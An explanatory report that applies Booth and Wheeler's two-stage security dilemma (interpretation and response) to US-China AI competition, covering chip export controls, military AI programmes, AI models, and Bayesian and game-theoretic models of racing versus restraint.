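# Booth and Wheeler's Dilemmas of Interpretation and Response in US-China AI Rivalry

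## What did Booth and Wheeler change in the idea of the security dilemma?

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself and another, unsure of its purpose, arms too, so that states that want only to be safe frighten one another. In their 2008 book *The Security Dilemma*, the international relations scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler redefined the idea as two decisions made under uncertainty. A government has to interpret a rival's military behaviour and then choose how to respond. The framework came out of a much older argument about fear between states, but Washington and Beijing now face both decisions over artificial intelligence (AI).

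### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack, dominate or destroy it, so each gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins.

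In 1951 the British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at an idea similar to Herz's. Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), a textbook chapter that reprints their book's main definitions, distinguishes the two men by where they think fear comes from. Herz thought fear creates a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield thought it grows from people's inability to see how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to others. Wheeler explains in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008) that Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming mutual suspicion, whereas Herz thought two adversaries could come to recognise each other's apparent hostility as a defensive reaction to their own conduct.

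The American political scientist Robert Jervis then asked why the problem is much worse at some times than others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma by its effect: many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Window bars protect a householder without threatening the neighbours, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended. Sir Edward Grey, Foreign Secretary before the First World War, told the king that Germany ran no risk comparable to Britain's, since no naval victory would bring the British nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and merchant ships in any quarrel.

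Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining these two variables gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States content with things as they are buy the same arms as aggressors, and everyone has reason to strike first. | A milder dilemma. New arms protect their owner more than they threaten the neighbour. |
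| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can buy defensive arms and will have some warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

Nuclear weapons show how much it can matter whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Land-based missiles could either retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a rival could infer little from their numbers. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not find other submarines. Jervis concluded that each superpower could build as many of these missiles as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate, provided both believed that this ability was all they needed.

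Jervis puts Europe before 1914 near the doubly dangerous case because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. He argues that the same period would have been doubly stable if they had understood the technology they possessed. Jervis also warns that a heavily armed state may only be insecure, in which case it will reduce its arms if others conciliate it but respond in kind if they confront it. His 1978 article therefore already includes the problems of interpreting a rival and responding to it, but as complications in a theory about weapons and geography, whereas Booth and Wheeler use them to define the security dilemma.

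### Two decisions, neither of them safe

Booth and Wheeler start from unresolvable uncertainty, which means that governments can never be completely certain of the present and future motives and intentions of those able to harm them. Future intentions matter because, as Booth and Wheeler observe, even if China's leaders trusted a particular American administration, they would have no guarantee about the next one. Uncertainty need not mean acute danger. The chapter compares it to a house with many rooms. The members of the European Union live in one of the better rooms, where they no longer target each other's territory and war has become practically unthinkable.

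The uncertainty has a material source and a psychological one. The material source is ambiguous symbolism, the difficulty of telling from a weapon whether its owner has attack or defence in mind. A shield looks defensive until someone carries it alongside a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have applied this reasoning to American missile defences. The Bush administration presented them as protection against a limited attack by Iran or North Korea. Critics replied that the United States could one day use its own missiles to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal and rely on the shield to stop the few that survived. (Jervis had noticed the same reversal thirty years earlier: under nuclear deterrence, a state that can protect its population becomes free to threaten others.)

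The psychological source of uncertainty is the other minds problem. Decision-makers in one state can never fully know what their counterparts in another want and fear. They can usually understand some of it, but national security planners demand very high confidence because mistakes can do so much harm. Governments make this harder by keeping secrets and sometimes by deceiving others. A government with peaceful aims also has no way to prove them beyond doubt.

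This uncertainty leads to the dilemma of interpretation. Decision-makers see a rival's military developments and must decide whether the rival is protecting itself or trying to change the status quo to its advantage. Once they have some answer, they face the dilemma of response, in which they can either try to deter the rival by signaling that they will react in kind or signal reassurance. Booth and Wheeler use "dilemma" in its strict sense of a forced choice between two alternatives, usually both unpleasant. They therefore place the dilemma in the decision-makers' position, whereas Jervis places it in the effects that one state's arms have on another.

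In Jervis's account, how easily outsiders can tell offence from defence varies, and where they can, the central feature of the dilemma disappears. Booth and Wheeler come close to treating ambiguity as permanent. Their description therefore still holds when nobody can classify the weapons, but they can predict much less well than Jervis which weapons will make a rivalry worse. The image of a house with many rooms allows that some relationships are safer than others, but it gives no measure comparable to Jervis's four cases.

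### Britain and German rearmament

The chapter's example is Britain in the mid-1930s, when the government was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. German rearmament could mean that the regime was rejecting the limits the Treaty of Versailles had placed on Germany's forces after the First World War, in order to regain the standing of an ordinary great power, or that it was preparing to overturn the European order. The evidence did not rule out the milder interpretation. British and French military staffs knew, for example, that German arms factories were not yet working at a wartime rate.

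Britain could confront the growth of German power, or it could reassure Germany about its place in Europe by accepting its new military status. If the defensive reading had been correct and Britain had chosen confrontation, that would have been misplaced suspicion. British pressure would have strengthened the nationalism that the humiliation of Versailles had already aroused, and might have made an enemy of a country that wanted only parity. According to Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026), rearming too quickly also risked wrecking the economy for a war that might never come.

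Now suppose the offensive reading was correct and Britain chose reassurance. Misplaced trust would have given Germany a head start in any arms race and left Britain open to coercion. It could also have encouraged Germany to ask for more. No policy removed both risks, because reducing one increased the other.

According to Chatham House, the seriousness of the threat was becoming clear by 1935, and the argument in London had moved on to how fast to rearm and at what cost. Booth and Wheeler would say that the relationship was ceasing to be a security dilemma. In their view, a government that concludes a rival is a definite threat no longer faces such a dilemma and should think of the relationship as a strategic challenge. It still has to make hard choices about money and timing, as the British did, but it no longer worries that the rival is only frightened and that its own arms are the reason.

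The dilemma of response is supposed to begin once a government has settled its interpretation, yet a government that settles on "definite threat" is no longer in a security dilemma. The two claims can be reconciled if most interpretations are working judgements that fall short of certainty. Booth and Wheeler say something close to this when they add that rational interpretation has to be continuous. A government can also be certain and wrong, believing that it faces a strategic challenge when its own confrontational policy is creating the hostility it sees.

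Booth and Wheeler use a separate term, the security paradox, for cases in which two or more actors seek only to improve their own security, provoke each other through words or actions, and all end up less secure. Many writers call this spiral the security dilemma. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*, for instance, presents a tightening spiral of hostility as the result students learn to associate with the term. Booth and Wheeler distinguish the dilemma from this possible consequence. A government can face the dilemma while relations are still calm, and it may handle the dilemma well enough that no spiral follows. If the term covers only the spiral, it cannot be applied until relations have already deteriorated.

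Security dilemma sensibility might help a government handle the dilemma well. This is the intention and capacity to see that a rival's military plans may have complicated motives, possibly including fear, and that one's own actions may have provoked that fear. It does not require believing that the rival is harmless. The standard example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to understand after 1985 how threatening Soviet forces looked from the West and offered to remove the most threatening of them. Booth and Wheeler side with Herz against Butterfield here, and much of their hope that states can dampen or even transcend security competition rests on this sensibility.

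Sensibility cannot resolve every security dilemma. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety but cannot make that bargain because of technology, shifts in relative power or their own demanding ideas of safety. For example, if each side feels secure only with the larger army, they cannot both feel secure, even if they understand each other perfectly.

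### Must the rival be benign?

*The Security Dilemma* (2007), which went on sale that November although scholars date it to 2008, was well received. *Briefly Noted* (2009), a notice in *Ethics & International Affairs*, called the two-level definition sophisticated and welcomed the concept of security dilemma sensibility for drawing attention to human agency, which earlier theorists had neglected. Jervis said in an endorsement that the book had already led him to rethink some aspects of his field, but publishers select such lines, so this is weak evidence of its influence.

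Shiping Tang, another theorist of international relations, published a long conceptual analysis of the security dilemma in 2009. Summarising it in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (2010), he wrote that Booth and Wheeler's account suffers from "serious misunderstandings". The clearest difference between them concerns malign intent. Tang reserves the term "security dilemma" for states that have none, and criticises another scholar, Paul Roe, for dropping that condition. Tang therefore calls the steady worsening of relations between Washington and Moscow from about 1944 to 1948 a classic spiral but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was a malign state.

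Tang judges whether a state is malign by its strategy. In this account, all states want power, and malign states pursue it by intentionally threatening others. A state that expands out of fear therefore counts as malign, and Tang rejects the notion of "defensive" expansion.

Booth and Wheeler's definition of the security dilemma does not require that the parties seek only their own security. It is hard to see how it could, because a government that already knew its rival was benign would have nothing to interpret. They place that requirement in the security paradox instead. To that extent, the disagreement is about which phenomenon should be called the security dilemma, and Mitchell (2019) has some reason to complain in *The cycle of insecurity* that disputes about definitions have obscured the concept's main insight.

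The 1930s show that the difference between the two definitions is substantive. Jervis writes that Nazi Germany was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to shape the world according to its values. Britain therefore never faced a security dilemma with Hitler by Tang's test, but by Booth and Wheeler's it faced one for as long as ministers could not tell what he wanted. Tang's version is better for explaining a conflict afterwards, because it separates wars of mutual fear from plain aggression. It also guards against the temptation, which Jervis identifies, to take comfort in a "no fault" story. Booth and Wheeler's version is weaker here because almost any armed rivalry counts as a security dilemma until one side makes up its mind about the other. A hawkish government can leave the dilemma simply by becoming convinced that its rival is hostile.

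But Tang's test is very hard to apply while events are unfolding. The same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and Jervis concludes that scholars need the archives to tell which. Even the archives may not be enough, since historians still disagree about whether the First World War arose from a security dilemma. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, which looks offensive. But Jervis argues that he wanted that leverage largely to keep West Germany without nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Tang would presumably call the threat malign whatever the motive. That classification is clear, but it leaves out the fear that a reassuring policy might have addressed.

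Tang accepts that outsiders struggle to know what a leader thinks at the time, but treats this as a separate question from whether a security dilemma exists. Tang suggests finding out by watching how a state behaves towards other states, or by sending it a signal of benign intent and studying the reaction. Sending the signal is already a response, so a government that does this has to act before it has finished interpreting the other state's intentions.

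## What can a government learn from a rival's AI chips, military programmes and models?

The United States and China had trouble interpreting each other's technology well before AI became the issue. Booth and Wheeler give the example of China's successful launch of an anti-satellite weapon in early 2007. The White House already doubted China's peaceful intentions, and the launch did not reassure it. But China could easily have justified the launch as a response to American plans. Its strategists worried that missile defences would let Washington control how a future crisis escalated. Beijing also said it wanted to limit competition in space weapons.

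These assurances were hard to check because much space technology has both civilian and military uses. Booth and Wheeler quote Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, who argued in 2006 that China could do nothing to convince American worst-case analysts that its space capabilities would never become a military threat.

AI chips and models are dual-use too. Booth and Wheeler wrote too early to discuss them, and most later writers on AI and the security dilemma start from Herz or Jervis. This report therefore extends Booth and Wheeler's framework by treating chips, military programmes and models as cases of the dilemma of interpretation.

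### How far should one signal move a government?

A government that cannot be sure what its rival wants can still estimate how much new evidence should change its view. Booth and Wheeler give no formula for this, so this section uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

Suppose officials think a rival has a 0.30 probability of being hostile and a 0.70 probability of being defensive. They then learn that it is building a large AI data centre. They judge that a hostile rival would be 90% likely to build one and a defensive rival 80% likely, since a defensive state also wants AI for its economy and its protection. Multiplying gives 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 for the hostile case and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 for the defensive one. The new probability of hostility is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33, so the officials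 have learned almost nothing about whether the rival is hostile.

Suppose instead that the rival agrees to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The officials think there is a 10% chance that a hostile state would agree to this and a 60% chance that a defensive one would. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.42), or about 0.07, that the rival is hostile.

| What the rival does | Chance if hostile | Chance if defensive | Probability of hostility, starting from 0.30 |
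|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a data centre | 90% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Accepts inspection | 10% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Refuses inspection | 90% | 40% | 0.49 |

How much an action reveals about a rival's motives depends on the ratio between the chance that a defensive state would take it and the chance that an aggressive state would. A data centre may cost billions and still reveal little, because both kinds of state want one. Accepting inspection is a costly signal, an action that conveys a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it.

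In these terms, ambiguous symbolism means the ratio is close to one, and the other minds problem means officials do not know the two chances well. If they thought a defensive rival only 30% likely to build the data centre, the probability of hostility would rise to 0.56 instead of 0.33. Two analysts who start with the same view of the rival and see the same building could therefore reach very different estimates. An analyst who thinks a hostile state would accept inspection as readily as a defensive one, because it expects to cheat, learns nothing when the rival accepts. Blair and Chen's worst-case analysts were in roughly this position.

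The calculation also covers only present motives. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state's intentions can change when its leaders change, or when it becomes powerful enough to do things it had never seriously considered. They have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Inspections this year would be weak evidence of how a government would behave with that much power.

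### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such chips make up much of the compute (chips and data centres) used to train and run AI models. Kot's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, begins with the dispute over the purpose of these controls.

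The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the chips could also speed up its decisions and improve its autonomous weapons. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, denied that the United States wanted to separate its economy from China's. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation.

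Some American observers did not believe this. Jon Bateman, an analyst Kot quotes, thought the controls would do far more economic damage than the military concerns could justify, and would openly block China from becoming an advanced economic peer. Chinese scholars report a similar view in Beijing. According to Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, China sees the controls as an attempt to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress.

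The design of the controls is consistent with both readings. Earlier rules had focused on chips made or modified for military use, while the new ones also covered ordinary commercial products. The export-control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, concluded that Washington now regarded any Chinese ability to make advanced chips as a security risk, regardless of who used them or why. If civilian chips reach the PLA anyway, a government with purely military aims needs a rule for the whole country, but a government that wanted to hold back China's economy would write much the same rule. Raimondo's and Yellen's assurances are weak evidence of which aim Washington had, since officials would probably have given them in both cases.

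### Why Washington stopped trying to tell buyers apart

Washington faced its own dilemma of interpretation over the Chinese companies buying the chips. Kot explains its change of policy through distinguishability, which for dual-use technology means how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. Earlier work treated this mainly as a property of the technology. Kot argues that it also depends on the country, and observes that Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips has troubled Washington less than China's rise. (The comparison is not very clean, because Taiwan is also a friend.)

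Kot's explanation rests on two features of a country, its state-business ties and its civil-military integration. State-business ties matter because a government can more easily press a company to hand over technology if the government owns shares in the company, finances it or has party officials inside it. Civil-military integration is the extent to which civilian and military industries share technology, staff and factories. The more they share, the more likely a chip sold to a civilian buyer is to help the armed forces.

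Kot tests the argument on one case, American export policy towards China from the early 1950s to 2025. He uses the strictness of the controls to measure how threatening Washington found China's dual-use technology. He relies mainly on English-language sources for the changes inside China, because he wants to know how American analysts saw them. He also wrote a program to collect entries from the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American exporters may not freely supply, and used a language model to classify the stated reasons for listing.

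In Mao's time Washington saw no meaningful distinction between China's civilian and military economies and embargoed nearly everything. In the 1980s the distinction hardly mattered, because the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and even sold it some military equipment. It became important after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, when Washington stopped selling arms but American companies still wanted to sell computers. From 1996 they could sell computers to China without a licence up to a limit of 7,000 million theoretical operations per second for civilian buyers and 2,000 million for military buyers. This approach was still in place in 2020, when 97.9% of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China went without a licence.

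Xi Jinping's policy of "military-civil fusion", which draws civilian firms into defence work, made it harder to believe that China's civilian and military sectors were separate. The number of Chinese entities on the Entity List for military end use rose from 132 in May 2019, just before Washington added the telecommunications company Huawei, to 712 in March 2025. These accounted for 66% of all Chinese additions. By April 2025 the list held 1,065 Chinese entities, slightly fewer than Russia's 1,083 and far more than the 185 from the United Arab Emirates, which came third. Kot sees the October 2022 controls as the next step, taken once officials had concluded that they could not keep up by listing companies one at a time.

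Kot concedes that a single case cannot show whether the theory holds for other rivalries. Causation is also hard to establish, because a government that already regards China as a threat will restrict exports and will also be readier to believe that Chinese companies work for the army. The best test would compare two periods of equal hostility in which distinguishability differed, but Kot warns that there may be no such periods. Hostility and distinguishability may be so hard to separate because, by Bayes' rule, officials learn very little from a purchase when civilian and military purchases look alike, so they fall back on what they already believed.

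Another weakness is that Kot infers how Washington interpreted China from how it responded. Booth and Wheeler treat interpretation and response as separate dilemmas, and governments can tighten controls while still unsure about a rival, or for unrelated reasons. The official case against Huawei in 2019 mainly concerned violations of sanctions on Iran, and Kot adds that Washington also wanted leverage in trade talks. The figures are good evidence that the United States acted against many more companies on military grounds, but weaker evidence of how certain it was about any of them. Some companies have contested their treatment. The smartphone maker Xiaomi, for example, sued over a separate Pentagon blacklist and was removed from it.

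Export controls can also make later interpretation harder. Four years before Washington imposed them, Meserole (2018) warned in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that strict controls on both sides would remove markets as a source of information about what each could do. A seller knows roughly what its customers have bought, but much less about what they smuggle or build for themselves.

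### Military programmes

When a programme is openly military, a rival government knows its purpose isn't civilian but still faces the older problem of telling attack from defence. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, says both governments have put AI at the centre of their plans to modernise their forces. Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", which broadly means building AI into the PLA's weapons and command systems. The target is for the PLA to be basically modern by 2035 and a world-class force by mid-century.

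On a defensive reading, China is catching up with a stronger military that operates close to its coast. China says it does not seek an AI arms race and wants military AI to stay under human control. China's 2017 national AI plan can support an offensive reading. According to Kot, it called for AI to help the country leap ahead of the United States in military capability. An American planner would worry that the PLA might use such a lead to take Taiwan.

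The United States has announced a large programme of its own. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 30 September that a new command would speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and said Ukraine's experience had shown the need for a system that could adapt quickly. American forces had also been struggling to buy and deploy cheap drones in large numbers. This all supports a defensive reading, but in the same speech, while introducing a separate project on future warfare, Hegseth spoke of achieving "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come".

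A Pentagon memo of 30 November, reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly, delivering "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange", which presumably means making weapons that cost the enemy more to stop than they cost to build. Large numbers of cheap drones could help defend Taiwan, but they could also attack Chinese ships and bases.

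Beijing can learn a lot from this about timing and organisation, particularly because the Pentagon needs Congress to pass legislation to set up the command fully. Washington learns less from a Chinese target date of 2035. Neither government learns much about the other's motives, because a frightened state and an ambitious one would both want these forces.

Public demonstrations have the same limitation. They help outsiders see how a military might use its new weapons, but not when it would choose to use them. Meserole recommended such demonstrations as a way to reduce uncertainty, citing a Chinese navy test of more than 50 drones.

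Rules of restraint are somewhat more informative than speeches. Qi cites a Pentagon directive that requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before deployment. These reviews take time and can delay a weapon, so the directive burdens the government more than a speech does. But the US government can change the directive, and rivals cannot easily observe the reviews.

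The most dangerous ambiguity in Qi's account concerns nuclear weapons. AI could improve reconnaissance enough for the stronger side to find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. If the weaker side feared this, it might feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. But better reconnaissance also warns of an attack, so the side that has it can sincerely call it defensive. American missile defence posed the same problem for China.

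### Models

Companies make most AI models, so a foreign government has to decide whether it can learn anything about the state from a new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human, and Chinese military researchers seem to have taken it as evidence about the American state. Patell and Guest quote research from 2025 that found that Chinese military writers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

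This fills part of a gap in Kot's thesis, which does not examine how China sees the United States. He suspects that Beijing finds it just as hard to separate American companies from the American state. Chinese strategists have long studied how the Pentagon draws on private industry, and Marxist theory rejects any clean division between political and economic power. They can also point to the Pentagon's recent contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Patell and Guest note are worth up to $200 million. These contracts make the Chinese inference about a Go program easier to understand, though they do not make the program a weapon.

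Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the success of OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022, made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind in technology and strategy, and also about threats to the regime and its ideology. China responded by regulating generative AI at home while building up its own capabilities. The technical success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States, and the competition intensified.

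ChatGPT does not fit neatly into Booth and Wheeler's choice between defence and attack, because a government may fear what a technology does to its citizens, whatever its rival intends. A popular chatbot outside the Chinese Communist Party's control could look dangerous to the party even if OpenAI meant China no harm. The framework can still describe how Beijing judged American intentions.

DeepSeek raised a more familiar suspicion in Washington, that its researchers had links to the PLA. Kot mentions press reports alleging such links, but says that public evidence of them remained limited. DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and adapt, so foreigners can examine what the models can do, but the PLA can also use them.

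Cyber capabilities are especially ambiguous. If a model can find flaws in software, its owner can use it to repair their own systems or break into someone else's, and the model's test scores will be the same either way. A developer might try to reassure outsiders by removing cyberattack material from the training data. Outsiders could test the public model and confirm that it had become worse at hacking, but they could not rule out a more capable private version. If a government treats a rival's companies as part of the state when they produce something alarming, then to be consistent it should also give the state some credit when they hold back.

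### Is China racing?

Scholars disagree about what these signals mean. Xiao thinks the AI competition has many features of Herz's security dilemma: no binding treaty governs the technology, each side suspects the other, both take protective measures, and everyone ends up less secure. The first three points are well supported. For the last, Xiao cites surveys showing widespread insecurity, which could have many causes besides AI. Even if AI caused it, this insecurity would be evidence of what Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox, not of the dilemma itself.

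Qi accepts that each side fears falling behind and speeds up in response, but denies that this is simply a security dilemma. In Qi's view, neither country is trying only to preserve the status quo, because both hope AI will change it to their advantage. This is a serious objection to Xiao's version, which depends on states pursuing their own security and harming others inadvertently. It is a weaker objection to Booth and Wheeler's, which does not require either side to be benign. But it suggests that the choice between "defensive" and "offensive" is too crude, as are the two types of rival in the Bayesian example, because a state can be both frightened and ambitious. Officials who have correctly identified a rival's ambition may still underestimate its fear.

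A third group doubts that China is running the race that Americans describe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, while the narrative that the race is already under way has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that could match people at most cognitive tasks, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on the spread of this narrative and on technology actors as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Companies that want government support or lighter regulation have a reason to promote this narrative. But Kot reviewed the related claim that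 entrepreneurs seeking profit from military AI drive the competition, and found only anecdotal evidence for it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people use "race" to mean different things. Kot, drawing on the defence analyst Paul Scharre, says that neither country spends enough on AI weapons to meet the usual definition of an arms race, though both compete hard to develop AI and spread it through their economies. China could therefore want more capable forces and a leading AI industry, as Qi says, without trying to reach superintelligence first. The chips, drones and chatbots that Washington can observe would look much the same in either case. Even if Rendall and colleagues are right about China now, its course could change. Zeng's account of ChatGPT suggests that China speeds up when it believes it is losing ground, so if the United States raced towards superintelligence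 while China did not, that could give China a reason to start.

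## Should a government deter or reassure when it cannot be sure?

A government must respond to a rival even when it is unsure what the rival wants. Booth and Wheeler observe that doubt or division among policymakers makes the dilemma of response harder, but they give no rule for resolving it. The government risks the same two mistakes that Britain did in the 1930s, misplaced suspicion and misplaced trust. A common approach in decision theory is to multiply the harm from each mistake by its probability and choose the policy with the lower expected harm.

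### The cost of each mistake

The officials in the earlier example thought a rival 33% likely to be hostile if it built a data centre and 7% likely if it accepted inspection. Suppose that deterring a peaceful rival would do their country 20 arbitrary units of harm, and reassuring a hostile one would do 80. If p is the probability that the rival is hostile, the expected harm is 20 × (1 − p) from deterring it and 80 × p from reassuring it. These are equal when p is 20 / (20 + 80), or 0.20, so reassurance has the lower expected harm only when p is below 0.20.

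If the government thinks there is a 0.33 probability that its rival is aggressive, the expected loss is 13.4 from deterrence and 26.4 from reassurance, so it deters a rival that it thinks is probably defensive. At a probability of 0.07, the expected losses are 18.6 and 5.6, so it reassures. The first result shows how the other minds problem can intensify a rivalry. The rival sees the deterrent measures but not the doubts behind them, and may conclude that the government has already decided it is an enemy.

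Many strategists would rate the harm from exploited trust far above 80. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". If the harm from exploited trust were 1,980, the threshold would fall to 0.01, and almost nothing the rival did to seem reassuring would be enough to justify reassuring it in return.

An AI race, though, has its own worst case, loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. Rendall and colleagues treat this as the new danger, alongside the familiar ones of being overtaken and starting a war. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that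 the consequences will grow with AI's capabilities. In the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race might be safer, because the dangerous time is a long, murky approach to powerful AI, when governments can easily misjudge each other. Her argument is mainly about war, however, and a faster race would still risk producing a system that nobody can control.

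Suppose deterrence takes the form of racing, and the risk of losing control adds 20 to its expected loss whatever the rival's motives. The threshold for reassurance rises to 0.40. At 0.33, the expected loss is now 33.4 from racing and still 26.4 from reassurance, so the government's choice switches from deterrence to reassurance.

The reversal does not hold if the rival races anyway. An AI system that escaped control in one country could harm every other country, so a government that held back would still suffer the loss of 20. Because that loss applies to both options, it does not change which one is better.

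| Assumption about loss of control | Cost of deterring at 0.33 | Cost of reassuring at 0.33 | Reassure below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such risk | 13.4 | 26.4 | 0.20 |
| Rival holds back if reassured | 33.4 | 26.4 | 0.40 |
| Rival races anyway | 33.4 | 46.4 | 0.20 |
| Only a hostile rival races anyway | 33.4 | 33.0 | 0.33 |

The last row is perhaps the most realistic, and in it deterring and reassuring come out almost equal. All these figures assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer adds to the danger, a government gains something by holding back even when its rival does not. The extra 20 also applies only to racing, so a government that deterred its rival by other means, such as better defences, might avoid it.

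### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Game theory can help assess whether the rival would hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and great-power conflict.

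The table gives one country's expected payoffs, with an illustration in which A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25.

| Choices | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival alone accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |

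When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 70 rather than 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 rather than 30 if the rival accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and get 50 although both would have had 60 by holding back. When c is 30, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, but so is mutual acceleration. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c. In the illustration that gain is 20.

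If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so c doesn't affect the comparison. Accelerating is then better however large the danger, which is also why the reversal failed in the earlier example.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is also restrained. In their model, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. The payoffs have the same order as in the RAND model when c is 30.

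The two models differ over whether the danger of racing outweighs the advantage of racing against a rival that holds back. Abraham and colleagues leave this open. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. That prospect would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An advantage that large probably also requires a very rapid jump in capabilities, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. And whoever ran the system could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if the assumptions used to justify a race are true, racing is too dangerous to be desirable.

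This is a good argument against people who believe in a decisive advantage but ignore what follows from it. It is less effective against a government that expects a smaller advantage and a smaller danger, because that government might still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The amount of trust required also varies widely. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. In the RAND model, the required probability is the expected gain from accelerating alone divided by the danger, c, so it is 67% when c is 30. To lower it to 11%, c would have to be nine times the gain. Katzke and Futerman say that the required trust falls as the stakes rise, but their low figure comes from illustrative payoffs. They also describe a state that would go ahead because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance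 that China will build one if it does not.

Neither model includes the dilemma of interpretation. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, and list this among their model's limitations. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their own survival first and are not seeking to expand. Officials who see a 33% chance that a rival is hostile cannot make that assumption about it. They do not know which game they are playing, because a hostile rival may value domination enough to make A much larger for it than for them.

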